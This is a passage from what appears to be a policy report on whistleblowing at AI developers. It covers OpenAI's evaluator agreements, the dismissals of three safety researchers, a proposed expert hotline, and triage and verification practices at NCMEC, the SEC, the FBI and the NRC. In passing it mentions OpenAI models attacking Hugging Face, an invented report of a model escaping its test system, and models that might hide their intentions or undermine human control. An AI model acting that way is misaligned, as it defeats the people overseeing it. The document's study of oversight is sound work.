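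Approved employees face a different problem, which is that OpenAI may be able to identify them. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule guards against publishing office gossip as fact. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to a statement, OpenAI learns what somebody has said and may be able to work out who said it from the approved list.

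Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. A serious finding could therefore reach people with power over the company even if the public never saw it. However, the pilot covers alignment tests, so the engineer's dangerous-capability test might well fall outside it.

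Transluce's published list of terms includes no right to go to a regulator. An evaluator who suspected a violation of law could rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects any individual. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy also lets OpenAI personnel report to outside authorities without telling the company first. It defines personnel to include anyone "providing services to OpenAI", which may or may not cover an unpaid evaluator working to inform the public. Even an evaluator with a clear legal right to report might lose access after reporting. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A government bank examiner does not depend on the bank's goodwill in this way.

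In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly over the limits on Apollo's access under a voluntary agreement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

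### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. At least two of them had dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their work. None of the three was known to have made a confidential report, but their case is relevant to anyone considering talking to an evaluator.

OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face in July, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

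CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had parted ways with the three after a thorough investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. ABC News noted that OpenAI was no more specific.

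The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each gave a different account:

- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood during an investigation without precedent, while the company was still writing the rules for it.
- Balesni had been negotiating commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He had done so in coordination with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
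- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking information about new model designs to the press. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) reports that Balesni separately said he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

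The two sides agree that Korbak had a role in communicating with METR, but disagree about whether particular communications went beyond it. Both could be partly right, because permission to work with an evaluator does not cover sharing everything, and an employee can misjudge the limit in good faith when the rules are changing. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the rule that Korbak allegedly broke, and the researchers have an interest in how the story is told. Wang's account does not involve outside organisations, so the three cases may have different explanations. There is too little public evidence to establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for raising a safety concern.

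Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on how its staff may deal with outside safety groups, a request that does not depend on who is right. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to drop METR or restrict outside evaluators, but it signed an agreement with METR the following month. Apollo's terms now make one rule clear to employees who are not on the approved list, which is that OpenAI will hear of any substantive approach they make. This is very probably not the kind of rule that Korbak and colleagues wanted.

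A worker who watched these events could reasonably conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky even when the employer has invited the evaluator in. OpenAI's policy protects reports to government bodies and Congress but lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An evaluator is a third party, so the worker's position depends on what the company authorised and on whether the two later agree about what that was.

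### The argument for a volunteer expert hotline

A hotline independent of the companies would avoid some of these problems. The case for the kind that Frazier proposed, with volunteers as the experts, has five premises:

1. Staff at frontier developers sometimes learn of dangers that nobody outside can see.
2. Many of them cannot judge how serious a danger is or whom to tell.
3. A qualified outsider could often help them after hearing a limited description.
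4. With that help, some people would make well-founded reports that they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and others would drop mistaken ones.
5. Calling the hotline would be less risky for them than the alternatives.

If all five premises hold, a hotline would alert authorities to more real dangers and waste less of their time. Volunteers would keep the cost low. The cases and the AIWI survey described earlier support the first two premises fairly well. The fourth is plausible but has little direct evidence. Labenz did consult friends before going to OpenAI's board, though he might have gone anyway.

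Critics can attack the third premise by questioning the experts' competence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. METR's staff had far better access at Anthropic than any volunteer on a phone line would, and they still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The reply is that many callers would have easier questions. Someone who has run dangerous-capability tests knows that a legitimate correction has a recorded reason and usually a repeat of the test. The volunteer only has to decide whether the matter deserves a proper look, not whether the company did wrong. This reply works for the altered test but is much less convincing for a caller who suspects that a model is hiding its intentions.

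Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because the field is small. A volunteer may own shares in the caller's company, work for a competitor that would gain from the company's trouble, or be friends with the manager the caller suspects. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A hotline could require volunteers to declare their interests and let the caller choose among them, much as Third Opinion does. This would not remove every conflict. Former employees of a developer understand its systems best, but they are also the most likely to own its shares and to recognise the caller from the details.

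Companies also have a fair concern about trade secrets. According to Transformer, executives fear that staff could release them under the guise of whistleblowing. A volunteer who works for a rival should not hear how an unreleased model works. A hotline can limit this risk by taking only general questions. The engineer could ask when it would be normal to change the result of a dangerous-capability test after the test had finished. The volunteer might answer that such changes are common but should always come with a written explanation. The engineer would then know what to look for without having revealed anything about the model, but would have to search the company's files for it, and the company may log who opens them.

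The most serious objection is that callers take a legal risk, which counts against the fifth premise. OpenAI's written policy promises to protect an employee who reports a suspected danger to the California attorney general. But a more cautious employee who first asks a volunteer whether the danger is worth reporting, and gives details, may have committed misconduct under the same policy. The volunteer might also be subpoenaed, or sued for obtaining trade secrets.

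A hotline could reduce both risks by operating as a legal service, with a lawyer taking the call and consulting the technical expert on the caller's behalf. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended legal privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs, and the same reasoning might cover an expert who interprets a test log for a lawyer. Courts apply the rule narrowly, however. The expert must be helping the lawyer give legal advice, and a caller who mainly wants to know whether a model is dangerous is seeking a technical judgment instead. A legislature could settle the matter by including approved hotlines among those to whom workers may lawfully disclose a danger. Without such a law, a hotline is safer than the alternatives only for callers who keep their questions general or whose concern raises a real legal question.

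## Triage: deciding which reports need attention first

A hotline for AI workers might have five new reports and only one technical expert on duty. Whoever reads the reports has to choose where to start, usually knowing only what the senders wrote. Mistakes in triage are harder to correct than later ones, because nobody investigates a report once its first reader has closed it.

### Severity, urgency, credibility and specificity

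A reader can ask four separate questions about a new report:

- Severity: how much harm would follow if the report were true?
- Urgency: how soon must someone act to prevent the harm or save the evidence?
- Credibility: how likely is the report to be true, given who sent it, how they could know, and whether the account is consistent?
- Specificity: how much detail does it contain that someone could check, such as names, dates, figures and documents?

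A frightening report can feel urgent even when it can wait, and a detailed report can feel true even when it is false. The table gives invented examples of these differences.

| Report | Severity | Urgency | Credibility | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A security engineer attaches a plan to run a much more capable model next year with no monitoring. | High | Low | High | High |
| A tester writes that the company will delete the logs of a minor fault tonight. | Low | High | High | High |
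| A respected researcher writes, under their own name, only that something is badly wrong with the newest model. | Possibly high | Unknown | High | Low |
| An unnamed sender gives file names and times for a model's escape from its test system, but describes software the company has never used. | High | High | Low | High |

These reports need different responses. The plan can wait a week for the right expert, but the recipient should call about the logs today, even though the fault is minor. The researcher needs a list of questions. The account of the escape is probably false, but the claim is so grave that the recipient should look for an easy way to check it before closing the report. Combining the four answers into one score would hide these differences.

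The report of the altered test is specific because the engineer can give both figures, and fairly credible because the engineer works on the team that ran the test. Its severity depends on what the test measured, and its urgency depends on the release date. The report should go to the top of the queue if the company plans to release the model on Friday, but it can wait if the company withdrew the model months ago.

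### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a recipient gets 1,000 reports, of which 10 are true and urgent. Its first readers are good: they flag 90% of the true and urgent reports and wrongly flag only 5% of the rest. They therefore catch 9 of the 10, and also flag 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. Of the 59 or so flagged reports, only 9 are real. As a formula, the share of flagged reports that are real is

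(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15%.

The 0.01 is the base rate, the share of all reports that are true and urgent. When the base rate is this low, even careful readers raise mostly false alarms. An investigator who finds that five flagged reports in a row were false alarms might conclude that the first readers are incompetent, although good readers would produce the same result.

If a first reading takes ten minutes and the follow-up on a flagged report takes four hours, staff would spend about 167 hours reading the 1,000 reports and about 236 hours on follow-up, including about 200 hours on false alarms. A recipient that budgeted only for the 10 real emergencies would quickly run out of investigators. Cutting the rate of false flags from 5% to 1% would reduce the number of flagged reports to about 19 and save 160 hours.

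The readers also missed one real emergency, which is among the roughly 941 rejected reports. A second reader of equal skill could reread them all in about 157 hours and would have a 90% chance of finding it, but would also raise about 47 new false alarms, which would take another 188 hours to follow up. Rereading only the rejected reports that would be grave if true would take much less time, about eight hours if there were 50 of them.

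This calculation assumes that the two readers make their mistakes independently, which they won't if the second reader sees only the first one's summary or if the report leaves out the fact that matters. In a 2020 review of the FBI's counterterrorism work, the US Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) noted that homegrown extremists had carried out more than 20 attacks since September 2001, some of them after the FBI had looked into the attacker and closed the file. These cases don't show how many files the FBI closed correctly, but they are a reason to reopen a closed report when new information arrives.

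### Millions of reports that look alike

The largest queue of this kind in the United States concerns child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report the abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. It escalated more than 53,000, or about one in 400, to law enforcement because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger. If readers had wrongly flagged 5% of the rest as urgent, they would have raised about a million false alarms, so NCMEC has to shrink the queue before people read it.

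It does this partly by recognising duplicates. Once analysts have labelled an image, software can use its hash, a code computed from the file, to recognise it when it turns up again. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. The labels also record details such as violence or the presence of infants, which helps the police decide what to look at first.

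NCMEC separates referrals, which contain enough information for the police to act on, from informational reports, which contain too little or concern images that many people have already reported. It counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports in 2025. Together these exceed the year's total, so the counts must overlap or include older reports.

This sorting doesn't show which uploaders are abusing a child. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises a 2024 study based on interviews with 66 people from technology companies, law enforcement and civil society. An officer may have two reports, each about someone who uploaded a single illegal file. If only one of the uploaders is still abusing a child, the officer can't tell from the reports which to investigate first. The researchers wrote in Lawfare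 that officers believed they were spending too much time on some reports and overlooking serious ones that seemed minor.

The Stanford researchers thought this inability to prioritise was a deeper problem than volume, and they traced it to several causes:

- Many companies left useful fields on the reporting form empty. Some executives would not spend engineers' time on it, and new staff did not know what the police needed.
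- NCMEC was slow to link reports about the same offender, partly because companies offered better pay and hired away its staff.
- A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC counts as part of the government. If it told platforms what to look for, their searches might become government searches, and courts might exclude the evidence.
- Another appeals court ruled in 2021 that the police need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the platform had viewed. Platforms often failed to say whether anyone had.
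- Platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and had often deleted it by the time the police asked for more.

Congress has since dealt with the last problem by lengthening the period to one year in the REPORT Act of 2024, as the researchers had recommended. The Act also requires platforms to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%, partly because of the Act. The police now have more information about these crimes, but also more reports to sort.

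Report quality has improved less clearly. In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports still lacked the information needed to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC publishes a list of companies whose reports often have this fault, and noted significant improvements in early 2026 by three of them: Amazon AI Services, Grindr and xAI. We cannot tell from these figures whether an officer choosing between two similar reports is now more likely to pick the right one.

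### How the SEC sorts its tips

The US Securities and Exchange Commission receives few enough tips for its staff to look at every one. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports about 27,000 whistleblower tips, about 12,000 of them from two individuals, so the yearly total is a poor measure of how many people have seen something wrong.

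A tip from the public goes through four steps:

1. The sender fills in an online form, which requires a description of the alleged wrongdoing and the name of at least one subject, such as a person, company or website. The system returns a submission number. The SEC's *Tips, Complaints and Referrals Intake and Resolution (TCR) 3.0 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2020) describes the form and the review that follows.
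2. Staff of the Office of Market Intelligence, the SEC's central office for tips, examine the tip and research it. At least two attorneys evaluate each one, according to National Law Review's *What happens after I submit a tip to the SEC Whistleblower Office?* (2018).
3. The staff record their findings and either close the tip or assign it. A promising tip usually goes to a regional office, a specialised unit or a group at headquarters. If it concerns an existing investigation, it goes to the team already working on it.
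4. The staff who receive it examine it in more detail and may open a "matter under inquiry", a preliminary stage before a full investigation.

Under the SEC's Enforcement Manual, staff should assess complaints for apparent reliability, detail and potential violations of securities law. A report of a danger from AI, however severe, would fail the last criterion if it involved no violation of securities law. Staff should refer complaints meant for another agency to that agency, but first consult the whistleblower office about any information that might identify the reporter.

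The manual's short list omits severity and urgency. The SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) does say that tips are more likely to reach investigators if they are timely, name the people involved, describe particular transactions or point to non-public documents. This advice suits fraud, where investigators mostly reconstruct past events. A recipient of AI reports would also have to consider what might happen in the next few days.

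Compliance Week reported that the SEC announced the central office in 2009, after admitting mistakes over the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Central intake does not guarantee that someone reads every tip in time. *SEC's Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers*, published by the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News, describes a person who filed a tip correctly but received no award because the SEC had not reviewed it. The claimant argued that investigators should have searched the system for related tips. The current manual encourages investigators to search before important decisions, such as opening an investigation, but lets them decide whether to search before closing one.

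### School tip lines

A report that a student has a gun needs an immediate response, while a fraud investigation can usually wait until morning. Colorado set up its Safe2Tell system after the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School. Students can report anonymously at any hour by phone, app or website, and state analysts pass each report directly to the local police and the school, which report back on what they did. Because both receive the warning, one can still act if the other misjudges the danger.

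Sandy Hook Promise, a nonprofit that families founded after the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, runs a similar system called Say Something. Counsellors staff its crisis centre around the clock and can exchange messages with anonymous senders. If they decide a tip is a "life safety" matter, they alert both the police and a team at the school. Other tips go only to the school team.

Thulin and colleagues (2024, *Pediatrics*) studied about 18,000 tips sent to the Say Something system in North Carolina over four school years. About a tenth of the tips concerned firearms, and staff treated roughly half of those as life-safety matters. Schools credited the system with more than 1,000 mental health interventions and with stopping six planned attacks. Because the study had no comparison group and the schools judged for themselves what a tip had prevented, we cannot tell how many attacks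 would have happened without the system. Still, the study shows that students will tell people they have never met about a danger, and that staff can sort such reports quickly enough for someone to intervene.

### How the FBI closed the Parkland tip

On 14 February 2018, a former student, Nikolas Cruz, killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two warnings about him. David Bowdich, then the FBI's deputy director, gave the Senate a timeline of both warnings (*Statement of David Bowdich*, 2018).

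The first came by email in September 2017 from a man in Mississippi. Someone with the username "Nikolas Cruz" had commented on his YouTube page, "Im going to be a professional school shooter." An agent and a local officer interviewed the man, and the agent searched databases and public sources. The agent closed the matter on 11 October, believing that nobody could identify the commenter. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairmen Gowdy and Goodlatte Release Key Takeaways from FBI Briefing* (2018), the agents could have sought YouTube's help but thought the local federal prosecutors were unlikely to agree.

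On 5 January 2018, a close friend of Nikolas Cruz's family called the FBI's national tip line in West Virginia. She gave his name, age and details of his social media accounts. She said he had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle, was mutilating small animals and wanted to kill people. She worried about him "getting into a school and just shooting the place up", according to the transcript quoted in MPR News' *Caller told FBI Florida shooting suspect 'going to explode'* (2018). She also said she had contacted the Parkland police.

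After the call, the operator searched the FBI's databases and found the closed matter from Mississippi. She now had a threat to shoot up a school under the name Nikolas Cruz and a warning from someone who knew a Nikolas Cruz with guns. She spoke to her supervisor, and the matter was closed without going to any field office. KSJD's *FBI Received a Tip Last Month About the Parkland Shooter* (2018) explained that, under FBI protocol, the tip line should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami office.

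It is still not fully clear why the two of them closed it, because they made no record of their conversation. The Ithacan, a student newspaper, reported that the tip line believed the call had no lead value. According to the House committee's summary, the operator asked none of the standard probing questions, and the FBI did not contact the Parkland police. The Hill's *Deputy FBI director on Parkland shooting* reports that when a senator asked about this, Bowdich said he did not know why the operator had not done so.

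Volume may explain part of the failure. The tip line handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 emails in 2017, and Bowdich estimated that one call in ten became a lead, according to WHYY's *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress* (2018). An operator who closes nine calls in ten may come to treat closing as the normal result. But this call described a grave danger, came from someone who knew the family, and contained plenty of detail to check. Bowdich accepted that it was enough for the FBI to open an investigation, but said nobody could know whether an investigation would have prevented the shooting.

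The operator's database search worked, and she consulted her supervisor as the rule required. But the consultation didn't provide an effective second check, perhaps because the supervisor relied on the operator's account of the call. If the supervisor had been required to read the caller's words and write down a reason for closing the matter, at least one of them might have noticed that there was no good reason to close it.

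The FBI soon doubled the number of special agent supervisors who review tips taken by other staff. A preliminary internal report recommended stronger oversight, better training and a record of what operators and supervisors tell each other. Later that year, the bureau told Florida's investigating commission in a letter that it would hire more staff and upgrade its technology (WLRN, *FBI Will Upgrade Tipline, Add Staff After Missing Warnings*, 2018). CBS Miami reported that the changes included a quality management team and the recognition of threatening key words.

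Key words would probably have caught the January call, but they don't help when someone passes a report on and nobody pursues it. A second review can find cases that still need action. In August 2024, DOJ OIG (2024) reported on how the FBI had handled tips about sexual offences against children, after reviewing 327 incidents. It flagged 42 cases for the FBI's immediate attention, according to Axios' *FBI still failing to properly handle child sex abuse cases, watchdog says* (2024), and found problems with how field offices shared tips. The 42 may not all have been triage errors, since the review also covered investigations and services for victims.

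### Sorting reports about AI

A hotline for AI workers would probably start with far fewer reports than any of these systems. If most came from insiders, a larger share might be true and urgent. The table again assumes that readers flag 90% of the true and urgent reports and 5% of the rest. It keeps the number of true and urgent reports at 10 and varies the total number of reports.

| Reports received | Real emergencies flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged reports that are real |
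|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | About 5 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 9 | About 500 | 2% |

With 100 reports, the recipient could have two people read each in full, so it would have no excuse for a second reading like the one in West Virginia.

The readers would need specialist skills, however. An operator at a school tip line knows that a gun is dangerous, and software can search for the word. Keyword searches would work badly on AI reports, because people who run dangerous-capability tests write about weapons and cyberattacks every day. The only detail in a serious report might be that someone had shortened the time a model was given to attempt its tasks, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. A generalist would probably give that report the lowest priority.

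A small hotline could use trained staff to take reports at any hour, since it could not keep an expert in every kind of test on duty overnight. The staff would ask every reporter the same few questions: what could happen, how soon, how the reporter knows, and what evidence might disappear. They would use the answers to decide whether to wake an expert.

School tip lines send reports directly to the school, which usually welcomes warnings of threats to its students and can act at once. Doing the same with AI safety reports would be dangerous, because the organisation best placed to act quickly is often the developer, which may also be the one the reporter fears. The hotline therefore needs to ask the reporter at the start whether it may contact the company in an emergency, and what information it must withhold.

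Volume could still grow quickly, because anyone can now use a chatbot to produce a long, plausible report in seconds. Automated reporting in good faith can also produce many reports with little usable information, as the CyberTipline shows. More than 1.1 million of its 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible abuse material in AI training data. Those reports contained no information about an offender or victim that anyone could act on. About 133,000 others indicated a link with generative AI but not how anyone had used it, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*. A few determined people can also fill much of a queue, as did the two who sent the SEC about 12,000 tips in a year.

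Fabricated reports would also weaken specificity, one of the four criteria. Readers tend to trust detail because inventing it used to take effort, but a chatbot can supply file names, dates and test scores for an incident that never happened. Specific details would still give an investigator something to check, but they would be much weaker evidence to the first reader that the report was true. Follow-up questions through an anonymous inbox would help more, including the kind that AIWI uses to keep impostors out of its survey.

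Closing reports merely because they read as machine-written would be a mistake. A careful insider might use a chatbot to disguise a recognisable writing style, or to write in a second language. Requiring a name would reduce the number of reports, but it would also deter the people with the most to lose. Limiting the number of reports per account would be less harmful, though a determined sender could open more accounts.

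A recipient could also use AI to sort reports. Software could group near-identical reports, much as NCMEC recognises copies of an image, and flag when two people seem to describe the same incident. The recipient should run this software on its own computers, since a report sent to a developer's commercial model might end up on the servers of the company it concerns. A person should read any report of grave harm before the software closes it.

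## What counts as a verified report

After triage, someone has to find out whether the report is true. People use the word "verified" for very different amounts of checking. Hotline staff might call a report verified once they have confirmed that the caller works at the company, while an inspector might do so only after seeing the fault in person. An authority that receives a "verified" report needs to know what the sender checked, because confirming the caller's employment may justify asking questions but not imposing a fine.

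### Five separate checks

| Check | What it establishes | What could still be wrong | The altered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The reporter is who they claim to be and was in a position to know. | A real insider can lie or misunderstand. | The engineer proves membership of the testing team. |
| Documents | The files are genuine and nobody has tampered with them. | A genuine file can contain a mistake or lack context. | The engineer's copy of the log matches the one on the company's server. |
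| Account | The story is consistent and fits what is known from elsewhere. | A careful invention is consistent too. | The date of the change falls between the test and the release. |
| Corroboration | Another source supports the story independently. | Both sources may have made the same mistake. | A colleague separately remembers the original figure. |
| Direct check | An investigator has seen the fact or reproduced it. | The investigator may have looked at the wrong thing. | An expert finds the edit in the log's history. |

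A report doesn't have to pass these checks in order. If an anonymous caller says a pipe has a crack, an inspector can look at the pipe without knowing who called. The source matters more when nobody can check the claim directly, such as when it concerns a conversation that left no record.

Corroboration is easy to overrate. If the engineer told two colleagues about the changed figure and both repeat it to a regulator, the regulator still has only one source. Investigators should ask each team member how they learned of the change before counting them as separate witnesses.

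### How much proof each action needs

An inspection needs less proof than a penalty because its purpose is to find out whether the report is true. The table suggests what proof would usually be enough for each action.

| Action | Evidence that would usually be enough | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question the reporter further | None beyond the report | It costs little and may produce evidence. |
| Order a company to preserve records | A specific and plausible account | Keeping files is cheap, and nobody can recover lost ones. |
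| Demand records or inspect | A consistent account, with some support for the source or documents | The authority needs the records to check the rest. |
| Delay a release briefly | Corroboration or a direct check, but less if the danger is grave and close | Delay is expensive, but the authority can end it. |
| Impose a penalty | A direct check or equally strong evidence, and a chance for the company to answer | A wrongful penalty is unfair and hard to undo. |

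For the actions short of a penalty, a simple calculation shows why the standard should vary. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *B* the benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

Suppose an unnecessary inspection does 1 unit of harm and an inspection that finds a real problem has a benefit of 19. The authority should inspect if the report has more than a 5% chance of being true. If unnecessarily delaying a release does 10 units of harm and a justified delay has the same benefit of 19, the threshold rises to about 34%. If the danger is ten times as great, so that the benefit of a justified delay is 190, the threshold falls back to 5%.

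These numbers are invented, and in practice *p* is a guess. The rule can also be abused, since anyone who invents a terrible enough danger can make drastic action look worthwhile. Authorities should therefore use it only for steps they can reverse. Punishment has its own legal standards. American regulators usually have to show that a violation was more likely than not before imposing a civil penalty, and prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, however grave the danger.

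### How the nuclear regulator checks a report

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants and other users of radioactive material, has one of the most detailed published procedures for checking reports, which it calls allegations. Its *Management of Allegations* (Management Directive 8.8, 2024) defines an allegation as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy in an activity the NRC regulates, "the validity of which has not been established". The claim need not involve a violation of the rules, and the NRC sets no minimum standard of evidence for accepting it.

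Any NRC employee may receive a report, and should pass it to a specialist coordinator within five days. The coordinator and the employee's supervisor first consider whether it raises an "overriding safety issue", meaning an immediate or significant threat to the public. Staff tell callers that they accept nothing off the record. They request a name so they can ask further questions and send the result, but they also take anonymous reports. If an anonymous caller rings again, staff can make a limited check of the source without a name by asking for proof that it is the same person, such as a code phrase agreed earlier or a detail that only the first caller would know.

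An Allegation Review Board then assesses how much each concern matters for safety, chooses how to check it and sets a date for completion. The board consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other responsible member of staff. Investigators and lawyers should also attend if someone may have broken the rules deliberately. The board normally meets within 30 days of the report's arrival, or as soon as possible for an overriding safety issue. Until it meets, staff generally don't start checking the report or discuss it with the plant's operator. Within the same 30 days, the reporter normally gets a letter restating the concerns, so they can correct any misunderstanding.

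The way the NRC checks a report affects how well it can protect the reporter's identity.

| Method | Who does the checking | What happens to the reporter's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection or technical review | NRC staff | Staff raise the issue without saying that a report prompted it. |
| Request for information | The operator, whose answer the NRC then reviews | The letter leaves out the name and details that could reveal it. |
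| Investigation of deliberate wrongdoing | The NRC's Office of Investigations | The office may disclose the name if it needs to. |
| Investigation of retaliation | The NRC's Office of Investigations | The employer learns the name, since the office can't investigate otherwise. |

Inspectors looking into a report normally don't know who made it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, though the directive lets managers name the person to assigned staff who need to know. Full investigations are much less common than inspections. The NRC's Office of Investigations opened 90 cases and closed 98 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

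The NRC closes a case with a letter that gives the facts, its evaluation and its conclusion on each concern. If the NRC relied on the operator's answer, the letter should also describe that answer and how the NRC checked it. If the reporter objects that the letter is inadequate, the board meets again and the NRC normally replies within 30 days.

### Asking the operator to check itself

Under the directive, staff are to request information from the operator whenever possible and appropriate. The operator is responsible for running the plant safely and can fix a fault immediately. It also has the people and records at hand, so a plant engineer could establish in an hour what might take an NRC inspector weeks.

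The obvious danger is that the operator will protect itself. The NRC therefore generally doesn't ask if any of four conditions applies:

- The letter would have to include details that could expose the reporter, and the reporter has not accepted that risk.
- The operator could use what it learned to undermine an investigation or inspection.
- The report accuses senior managers or the people who would normally receive the letter.
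- The information came from another agency that objects to sharing it.

If there is an overriding safety issue, the NRC will normally ask the operator at once, even if one of the conditions applies, because people near the plant could be harmed while the NRC tries to keep the inquiry secret.

The letter asks the operator to explain who carried out its review, how independent and qualified they were, and why it chose the number of people it interviewed or samples it examined. NRC staff should verify some of the answer by other means, either through an independent inspection or just by confirming that the procedures and calculations the operator cites exist and apply.

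An earlier version of the directive had staff refer as many reports as possible to operators. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected in a letter to the NRC after a panel discussion in February 2009, and asked it to refer as few as possible. The current wording is more cautious but still favours asking the operator. That is sensible for a broken valve that an inspector can look at afterwards, but much riskier when the operator also controls the only evidence.

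### How many reports the NRC confirms

The NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, nuclear materials and their suppliers in 2024, compared with 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. An allegation typically contains one to three concerns. In 2024 the NRC substantiated 18% of reactor concerns and 39% of materials concerns, with some cases still open. The averages for the five years through 2024 were about 22% and 47%.

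The four out of five reactor reports that the NRC didn't substantiate weren't necessarily false. The NRC can close a concern because it has too little information to decide, or because the reported facts were right but didn't amount to a safety problem or a violation. The higher rate for materials may partly reflect how easy some of those concerns are to check, since they include radioactive products sold online, which NRC staff can look up themselves.

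An investigation's findings can depend heavily on whom the investigators interview. At the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida, reports from people on site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, many of them about staff being afraid to raise safety concerns. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that those employees felt free to speak. A separate team interviewed about 75 people in operations, where most of the complaints originated, and found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have missed the problem if it had relied on the first set of interviews.

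The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows that reports about Saint Lucie from all outside sources then fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. Staff may have become more willing to talk to their managers, or they may have given up on the NRC, and the count doesn't show which. But inspectors who returned in March 2025 and spoke to 29 people, most of them in operations, found no new problems of this kind.

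At Quad Cities in Illinois, one anonymous reporter made a similar complaint in 2024. The complaint was too vague for the NRC to evaluate.

### Harry Markopolos's warnings about Madoff

An authority with every power it needs can still fail to verify a report if its staff don't know which check matters. In December 2008, Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing clients with money from new ones. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst with no access to Madoff's firm, had sent the SEC versions of his complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly steady returns and an unrealistic claimed volume of options trading.

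Markopolos told Congress that it took about four hours of modelling to prove Madoff's strategy couldn't produce the returns he reported, though his team spent several hundred hours on the details (*SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*). Someone with the right training could therefore have repeated the central calculation in an afternoon. Two investigators in the SEC's Boston office took him seriously, but he testified that the New York office showed no interest (The Washington Times, 2009).

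The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, later investigated what had happened. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive complaints about Madoff from different sources between 1992 and 2008. The SEC responded with two investigations and three examinations but never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff was making the trades he claimed. Kotz's outside experts considered this the most critical step in checking for a Ponzi scheme. The SEC had several chances to take it:

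- In 1992, staff wanted trading records that an independent clearing house held, but got them from Madoff instead of from the clearing house.
- In one of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, staff drafted a request for trading data to the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry regulator. They never sent it, saying that the data would take too long to review.
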